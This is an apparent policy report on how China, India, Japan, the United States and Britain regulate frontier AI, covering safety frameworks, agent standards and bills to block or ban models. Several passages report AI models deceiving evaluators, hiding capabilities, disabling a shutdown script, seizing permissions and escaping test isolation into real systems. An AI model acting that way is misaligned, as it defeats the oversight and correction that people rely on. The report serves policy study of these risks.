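According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern through standards, regulation and supervision. They do not accept that safety requires slower development. Article 3 of the 2023 measures commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security", and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the formula on September 15, 2026. Guo also called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

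Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation. Wen said officials should identify specific risks as the technology develops and match safeguards to them. Wen argued that this would help innovation, because users would trust the products and because unsafe innovation could become destructive. On this view, a general pause would give up the benefits of AI without helping regulators identify which risks to control.

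The approach suits harms that officials can see and correct, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is riskier when the first clear sign of danger is a disaster, or when a dangerous model is already on thousands of private computers.

Part of the confidence comes from expecting the danger to arrive later. Chan writes that Chinese companies have less computing power and think that AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still far off, and that policymakers seem to agree. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kinds of risk that American companies describe. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". That approach would prepare them poorly for a model that escapes the first time it is able to.

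In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. State media dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve US dominance. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

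### Three frameworks in three years

Beijing's interest in frontier risks is easiest to follow in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Frameworks that TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 a useful indication of how China's AI policy community thinks and a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies.

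Version 1.0 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power on its own, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that such a system could emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles. According to a 2025 China Daily report, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework's aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival.

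TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as present. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people may be unable to predict or control the outcome. The framework describes models that take system permissions without authorization, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and others that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and then entered real outside systems. The last example closely matches the summer's incidents at OpenAI.

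The framework also notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It proposes research into shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, but the same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

The framework's new material focuses most on agents. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the appendix on agents to personnel management. Under the appendix, an organization should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also grades risks on five levels so that safeguards can be stricter for more serious risks.

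The framework covers frontier risks alongside threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. A company could cite it to support almost any safety program, including one that pays little attention to loss of control. The framework constrains companies only when the CAC or another regulator turns a passage into a requirement.

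### From guidance on agents to a mandatory standard

In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and asked developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behavior. Under the policy, users should know what decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

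CNA describes these as rules that developers must follow, but Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them implementation guidelines, which fits their Chinese title better. A document of this kind states what the government expects and does not normally carry penalties of its own. This policy is also a plan for spreading agents through the economy. It lists 19 uses, from scientific research to government services, and supports a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Officials want agents to be controllable partly because companies will not otherwise trust them with important work. A Xinhua article of November 12, which the CAC republished, lists privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of behavioral control among the obstacles to large-scale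 use.

China has begun drafting a national standard for agent safety that would be mandatory, unlike the standard behind chatbot filings. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. An earlier 90-page report on agents by TC260 gives some idea of what the standard might contain. The report identifies 11 threats and concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

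On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, spoke more directly about frontier models, calling for particular vigilance over those that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. A mandatory standard requiring developers to secure their test environments would address this danger well before public launch, at a stage the filing procedure does not cover.

### A promised law and a warning from the Party

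China has no single AI law. Its revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures exempt. For now, the announcement is a statement of intent. Chinese experts have also drafted AI laws, which *AI Safety in China* covered in October, but these drafts do not bind the government either.

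That November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In May, on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan had said that the subject was much higher on the government's agenda than before but that officials were still undecided about it. An essay in *Qiushi* has no legal force, but officials throughout the system read it as a sign that they can safely raise the subject.

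### Could China turn the check on frontier dangers?

*China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Compliance Week, 2026) expresses an increasingly common view in its title. China already has a regulator whose approval companies wait for, a list of risks, and the right to inspect training data and algorithms. TC260 could add hacking, biological weapons and resistance to human control to the list, each with its own pass mark, without a new law.

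In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But in July another body under the same ministry began building a benchmark with six headings: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that this benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard has the same number of risks and categories, which suggests that the benchmark's designers started from the existing list.

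Testing for dangerous capabilities would also require the CAC to have different skills. A trained reviewer can recognize a forbidden answer about Taiwan in seconds, but judging laboratory instructions for a weapon takes biologists and perhaps, as in the American tests, classified information. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that China has no specialized central body for AI safety like CAISI and that several ministries share the oversight. They see no political obstacle to stronger rules, so Beijing may be able to fix the shortage of expertise fairly quickly with money and staff.

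The limits on scope would be harder to remove. A new test in the standard would apply only to services that have to file. The government would have to amend the measures or pass a law to cover internal use or models offered only for download. It would also have to restrict something it has encouraged if it wanted to cover open-weight models. Concordia AI does not expect even China's new draft export controls to end open-weight releases. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind, but that Beijing might then close off access without sharing what had happened.

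Secrecy would weaken a stricter check even if the tests were good. Colville reports that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, removed a public list of software flaws its model had found and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. If the CAC tested a model for dangerous capabilities, foreign governments and independent researchers might never learn the result, or whether the CAC had overlooked a bad one.

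As of December 2026, China's pre-launch assessment is mainly a tool for controlling information, though it also protects personal data and consumers. The claim that China could easily extend it is right for public chatbots, where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already has the authority and mostly lacks the right tests, but much weaker for unreleased and downloadable models. The mandatory agent standard will be the first good evidence of how far Beijing intends to go, because companies will have to obey it and its drafters can decide whether it applies before launch.

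## India and Japan: innovation first

As of early December 2026, no law in India or Japan requires a developer to test a frontier model, report on it or obtain permission before release. In 2025 both governments chose to promote AI and deal with harm mainly through existing laws. In the autumn of 2026 both began preparing new legislation, though neither has published a plan to require approval before release.

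### The case for waiting

According to The Telegraph India (2026), S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, argued in January 2026 that AI was "still in a phase of innovation" and that early regulation could "throttle" it. Supporters of voluntary testing in the United States and Britain also worry that fixed rules go out of date. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules shows that early legislation can face problems.

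Supporters also point out that India and Japan mostly use AI that others build. Vidhi Udayshankar of the law firm Ikigai Law said adoption had driven India's progress so far, and listed health care, agriculture, education and public services among the areas that could benefit, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use* (2026) reported on October 1 that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called the use of high-performance AI across society "essential" to her growth strategy. If a country's main problem is that too few businesses use AI, a rule that delays a new model makes it worse.

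The third argument is that ordinary law already covers most harms. Laws on fraud, privacy and injury apply whether or not AI is involved, and regulators who know an industry can fill the gaps. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the Indian think tank The Dialogue, gave NDTV the example of India's securities regulator. It requires investment advisers to tell clients how much they rely on AI and holds the advisers responsible for the decisions. Rizvi thinks this approach gives start-ups room to experiment and gives people who are harmed a clear route to redress.

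This works well when a known person or company used AI to do something already illegal, but less well when AI agents act on their own. Japan set up a panel in November 2026 because current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible when an agent makes an unintended purchase, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. The panel hopes to report by June 2027.

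### India's "middle path"

India briefly took a much stricter approach in March 2024, when the IT ministry advised large platforms to get government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released on November 5, 2025, recommended focused amendments to existing laws instead of a separate AI act. The ministry concluded that existing law could address many of the risks and that the main difficulty was slow and unpredictable enforcement. It proposed self-regulation by industry, graded penalties, and a group to coordinate policy across government. Krishnan described this as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much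 Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) objected that the ministry blamed weak enforcement but offered no remedy beyond urging regulators to be vigilant. The guidelines addressed only deepfakes in detail.

In January 2026 Krishnan called India's approach a "middle path". He said Europe had legislated "even before AI had started", while the United States had an almost "laissez-faire" system that relied on private contracts and later court rulings. India would put innovation first and step in on specific problems.

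His description of Europe is only partly fair. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but legislators settled the duties for frontier models in 2023, when several were already on sale. For a frontier developer, India's approach was also closer to the American one than to the middle, because neither national government required anything before release.

The ministry did act on specific problems. In February 2026 it added duties concerning deepfakes to its internet rules, and in June the central bank published draft guidelines on the risks of the models that financial firms use, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). On October 30 the telecoms regulator proposed making phone companies responsible for any AI in their networks and services, including AI bought from vendors, and requiring them to report serious failures. An Indian regulator can easily enforce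 such rules against an Indian phone company, but the company may have no way to examine the model it bought, and the proposal places no duty on the developer.

### India's turn toward legislation

The Indian government changed course on October 8, 2026, when IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said it was time to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. He was speaking at the New Delhi launch of a World Bank report that advised poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan said the bank's advice resembled India's earlier proposals, but that times had changed since the bank wrote it and people now described "existential risks" far more explicitly (Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*).

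On October 23 Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks had "crossed a threshold" that called for a law. He still said India's bias was toward innovation and criticized what he saw as a European habit of trying to "swat" every new idea early. But he wanted people to keep control of AI agents and models, with "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". Hindustan Times noted that he did not say who would do the stopping, and he gave no details of the regulator or the penalties.

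Vaishnaw also said on October 8 that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry," according to Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. He calls the approach "techno-legal", meaning that the state should combine law with technical safeguards.

The ministry missed its deadline. On December 6, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* reported that officials were still revising the paper to cover advanced models and encryption, and gave no release date. One official complained that whenever the paper was ready, something new happened. The week before, US agencies had urged a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would delay its next model until it had adequate safeguards.

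The delay supports the view that detailed rules go out of date quickly. It also shows that a government waiting for the technology to settle could wait indefinitely. Officials plan to avoid the problem by setting broad principles and leaving the details to each sector's regulators.

It is therefore not yet known whether India will propose a duty that applies before release. The headline of NDTV Profit's November 16 article, *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, suggests that it might, but the article's unnamed sources said only that the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. They also said a draft law was in its final stages. Eight days later, officials told NDTV that even the consultation paper was still under internal review and that other ministries had yet to see it. The December delay makes this later account more likely.

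The officials who spoke to NDTV preferred to build on existing law. They mentioned a liability framework, testing standards for AI systems and a possible AI safety institute, although Mint says the government is already putting India's institute into operation. The officials did not propose a law requiring developers to meet the testing standards before launch, which would make the standards a pre-release rule.

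Indian officials have a reasonable argument for leaving rules to each sector. In November, one told Hindustan Times that "if MeitY [the IT ministry] gets tight, it affects everyone", whereas a bank regulator can be strict with banks alone (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). A frontier model is harder to fit into this scheme because its developer sells the same model to banks, hospitals and phone companies, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

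India looks unlikely to pass a law before the spring. NDTV Profit reported that the public may have 60 days to comment and that the government was considering legislation in the Budget Session of parliament, which normally opens around the end of January. Even if the ministry had published the paper on December 7, a 60-day consultation would have run into February. N. S. Nappinai, a lawyer at India's Supreme Court, told NDTV that India's caution about regulating technology had consistently led to long delays, and called for a robust AI law soon.

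### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to encourage the technology. An expert panel had advised the government in December 2024 to legislate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, Jiji Press reported. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the law as a response to the country's lag in developing and using AI and to many people's worries about the risks. An official outline on the government website Japanese Law Translation gives the aim of making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

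The act, which took full effect on September 1, 2025, places few obligations on companies. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or provide AI products and services to cooperate with government measures. It also encourages them to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

Article 16 allows the government to gather information about how companies develop and use AI, and to analyze cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance and advice, provide information and take "other necessary measures", but companies that do not comply face no fine.

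Chambers reads the act as allowing officials to disclose relevant information publicly, which could embarrass a company that refuses to cooperate. But the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) noted in its autumn newsletter that policymakers had only discussed naming such companies and had set up no formal procedure for it. According to the firm, the lack of binding duties is meant to guide companies without holding back innovation.

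Japan uses the same method for training data. In August 2026 a government panel broadly approved a code that asks generative AI companies to disclose what data they train on. The code is not binding, but a company that accepts it must either follow each principle or explain why it does not, Jiji Press reported.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024, evaluates the safety of models and publishes guidance on how to test them. Like its British counterpart, it has no legal right to demand a model from a developer.

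### Japan's plan for penalties

The voluntary system did not give the government all the information it wanted, because some companies refused to cooperate when officials investigated under Article 16. A Cabinet Office working group disclosed the refusals on November 18, 2026, without naming the companies, according to the news site 日本時事新聞.

The group had found other weaknesses at its first meeting in October, which the same site covered in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Article 16 applies only after someone's rights have been harmed, so one member asked whether officials could demand a report when there was only a threat of harm. Another pointed out that industry laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and experiments without rules. Those laws therefore don't cover models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

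On November 27 a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the act. It would cover highly capable AI services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, including foreign ones. Training compute is one possible measure of capability. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and Korean reports, adds that the deadline for telling the government has not been decided.

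If a chatbot gave users working instructions for attacking a power grid, Japanese officials would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a good reason, they could order it to act. The company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed that order or refused to hand over information. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text contains no figure. California's maximum is $1 million.

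The working group deliberately kept the penalties indirect. It considered regulating AI development or use as such inappropriate and saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI. One member had raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties when public safety was at stake. Google asked the group not to impose duties before a company offers a model. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding incident reports and a risk report every six months, 日本時事新聞 reported.

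The plan is closer to Google's position on pre-release duties. A company would need its safeguards ready when it launched a service, so it would have to do some of the work beforehand, but no official would check that work before the launch. The panel has not decided whether to allow inspections of company premises. The AI Safety Institute could carry out technical investigations.

Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who works on the reform, said its purpose was to ensure the state can get the information it needs in an emergency, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The government plans a public consultation and wants to pass the amendment in the 2027 ordinary session of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

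Meanwhile, the Japanese government continues to promote AI. In late November, a government council began discussing how to relax rules that hinder AI adoption, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that earlier that month Takaichi called for closer international cooperation on AI safety at a meeting hosted by France, but did not sign the final document.

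### Releases that no court can reverse

Relying on existing law until harm appears makes sense if the first harm is small enough to learn from. The victim of a deepfake can sue, and a phone company can switch off a faulty system. But no court can recall the copies of a dangerous open-weight model, and Japan's planned orders could not recall them either. A member of the working group asked what Japan should do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

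Defenders of waiting can reply that a country that builds few frontier models gains little from its own pre-release rules. If an American or Chinese company publishes a model, people in India can download it from a foreign server. An attacker in a third country can use it against a Japanese hospital, whatever Japan decided about its release. Vaishnaw similarly said that rules for AI must be "globally aligned" because the digital world has no physical borders.

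The reply is strong for foreign open-weight models. It is weaker for chatbots and other hosted services, which a government can keep off its market, as China does. Doing so would hurt a country that depends on foreign models, however. The reply is weakest for models built at home. India has selected 20 domestic foundation models for development, and Japan has developers such as Sakana AI and SB Intuitions. If a developer in either country built a dangerous model and planned to publish its parameters, its government would be best placed to stop the release, but neither country's current law clearly gives officials the power to do so.

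## Proposals for a government power to block models

In the United States and Britain, some legislators, researchers and campaigners want the government to be able to block a frontier model before its release, and some want to ban the most powerful models. None of their proposals was law in early December 2026. The nearest existing powers are the EU's ability to have a model withdrawn and China's control over public launches.

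Supporters mainly object that companies judge the safety of their own products. Developers told a House of Commons committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette because the companies themselves say that success could end human life. If the companies are right, a fine or a lawsuit after release would come too late.

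### The Senate draft

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would put a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe and let companies challenge that decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

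The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as "reasonable". New York's governor objected to a similar gap in her state's ban on unreasonably risky deployment.

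The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill before the election. In November he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

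### The House bills

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to an approval regime. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, MeriTalk reported.

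The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar deadline in a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI. Under such a rule, an agency without enough staff lets models through by default. If models were instead blocked until the agency finished testing, it could hold up every launch.

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could release a model without permission, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict it on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of casualties or damage on roughly the scale that California's SB 53 covers. The power would also cover development and internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify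 the order, and then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

This power could in principle have applied to the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face breach, but the secretary would have needed to know about the model and consider the danger imminent. For the largest developers, some of that information would come from licensed outside verifiers, which the bill requires to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

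Democrat Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply even later, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Lieu introduced the bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. As written, the bill would probably not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

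An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would also make testing compulsory. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying.

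### "Guardrails for Growth"

In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed broader powers than any of these House bills would grant. Its November report, *Guardrails for Growth*, recommends a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

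SCL lists the ten gaps in British safeguards on which the committee based this plan. Ministers have not defined unacceptable harm or set thresholds for risk. The state has no legal power to examine models or to halt unsafe development and deployment, and nobody independently verifies what developers claim. The law does not adequately control training, testing and internal use. It requires neither an independently reviewed safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed nor reports of incidents and near misses. The other gaps are weak safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate liability rules and too little protection for whistleblowers.

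The report does not bind the government. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, which Mondaq does not expect to open before late 2027. Even if ministers accepted every recommendation, Britain would therefore go at least another year without a power to block models.

### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial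 Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before the bill, Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, and published accounts differ. The early summary includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a later version, under which a system must exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorization. OpenAI's models entered secured systems in July. If any one criterion is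 enough, the bill would ban models that already exist, but if a model must meet them all, a developer could argue that its model misses one.

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by its ability to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom, rather than by comparison with human intelligence. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". A weakness of this definition is that it might cover a model that is very good at hacking but mediocre at everything else. Parliament scheduled the second reading for November 13, but the bill has no government backing, and Mondaq notes that bills from individual members rarely become law.

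Supporters of the American ban include a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a power to block unsafe models but considers a ban or pause unworkable and undesirable. His November 30 outline also suggests a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied that only a ban on uncontrollable AI would be enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

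| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what test | At what stage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Federal government, subject to court challenge | "Unsafe", still undefined | Before release | Talks stalled in September |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Help with serious cyberattacks or weapons | Before release and after major changes | In House committees |
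| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or deployment | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | After release | In a House committee |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | New British regulator | Limits that ministers would set | Training, testing, deployment and use | Recommendation only |
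| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New federal department | Superhuman ability, or ability to disempower humanity | Development and deployment | Introduced in both chambers |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | British government | Ability to seriously damage national security | Development, deployment and operation | No government backing |

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of approval often argue that governments already require proof of safety for other dangerous products, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Each of these comparisons is partly apt.

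A drug company tests a medicine in stages and must show the regulator that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use in a stated group of patients. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and the same model may help a child with homework and a criminal with malicious software. Under the FRONTIER Act, which borrows the drug standard, outside verifiers would judge whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But no trial could measure the total benefit to millions of people using the model for different things. Supporters can answer that doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the regulator never assessed, and that officials could check models for a few specific dangers, as the NSA would. Such checks are workable, but passing them would show only that a model lacks those particular dangers.

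American regulators certify large airliners against an agreed standard, under which a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a figure because they know how often parts fail and have investigated crashes for a century. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a model's chance of escaping its developer's control. The lack of such a figure need not rule out an approval system for models, since the United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, long before engineers had these numbers. But early decisions about AI would depend heavily on officials' judgment.

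Nuclear licensing is the best precedent for acting early, because a company needs permission before it builds a reactor. A similar rule for AI would require permission before training. But the US regulator took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about six months. A review lasting years would either halt development or approve models that were already outdated.

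Reviewing only major changes would help, but someone has to decide which changes are major. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk. The US regulator certified it as a version of an older aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes, caused in part by its new flight-control system, killed 346 people.

Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a different approach, licensing AI companies much as banks are licensed. Bank supervisors license an institution and keep monitoring it, so they do not have to approve every loan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress and smaller ones a charter from a new authority, with renewal every ten years. Because models change quickly, supervising companies suits them better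 than certifying each version. But Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would still require federal approval of high-risk systems before release, so it would keep some of the difficulty of certifying individual versions.

### Could a president abuse the power?

A government could use the power to block dangerous models against companies it dislikes. The Trump administration had already quarreled with Anthropic over military uses when, on June 12, 2026, US export controls forced the company to halt access to two of its models. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government may have had sound security reasons, but the episode shows how quickly it can take a company's main products off the market. In September, Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND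 SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

The same episode supports the other side, because the government needed no new law to act. A statute could make such action harder to abuse by specifying the test, requiring written reasons and giving the company a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not clearly stop them from relying on other grounds, such as export controls.

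Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with tighter limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and only a federal judge in Washington could order it. These limits would protect companies from a vindictive president, but officials would have to persuade a judge while a dangerous model was still running.

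### Who writes the rules, and who escapes them

Anthropic's draft raises the suspicion that the largest companies will shape the rules in their own favor. It would allow a suspension only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Companies could pay their own evaluators, which Truthout calls a conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A demanding license could also protect large companies by keeping out rivals that cannot afford the paperwork.

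Careful drafting can deal with part of this. Anthropic's draft bars payments that depend on an evaluation's outcome, and the FRONTIER Act imposes its heavier duties only on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Government testers would be more independent than evaluators paid by a company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that they might also be faster, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. But the government would have to compete with the companies for engineers who understand these models.

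Open-weight models also limit any blocking power, because nobody can recall copies once they are released. Lieu's shutdown power, for example, would be of little use against such copies. Supporters answer that this is why the state must act before release, and the Commons committee asks for special safeguards for these models. A national veto would not reach foreign developers, so Sanders and Casar would also pursue international agreements and export controls.

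### The new Congress and public opinion

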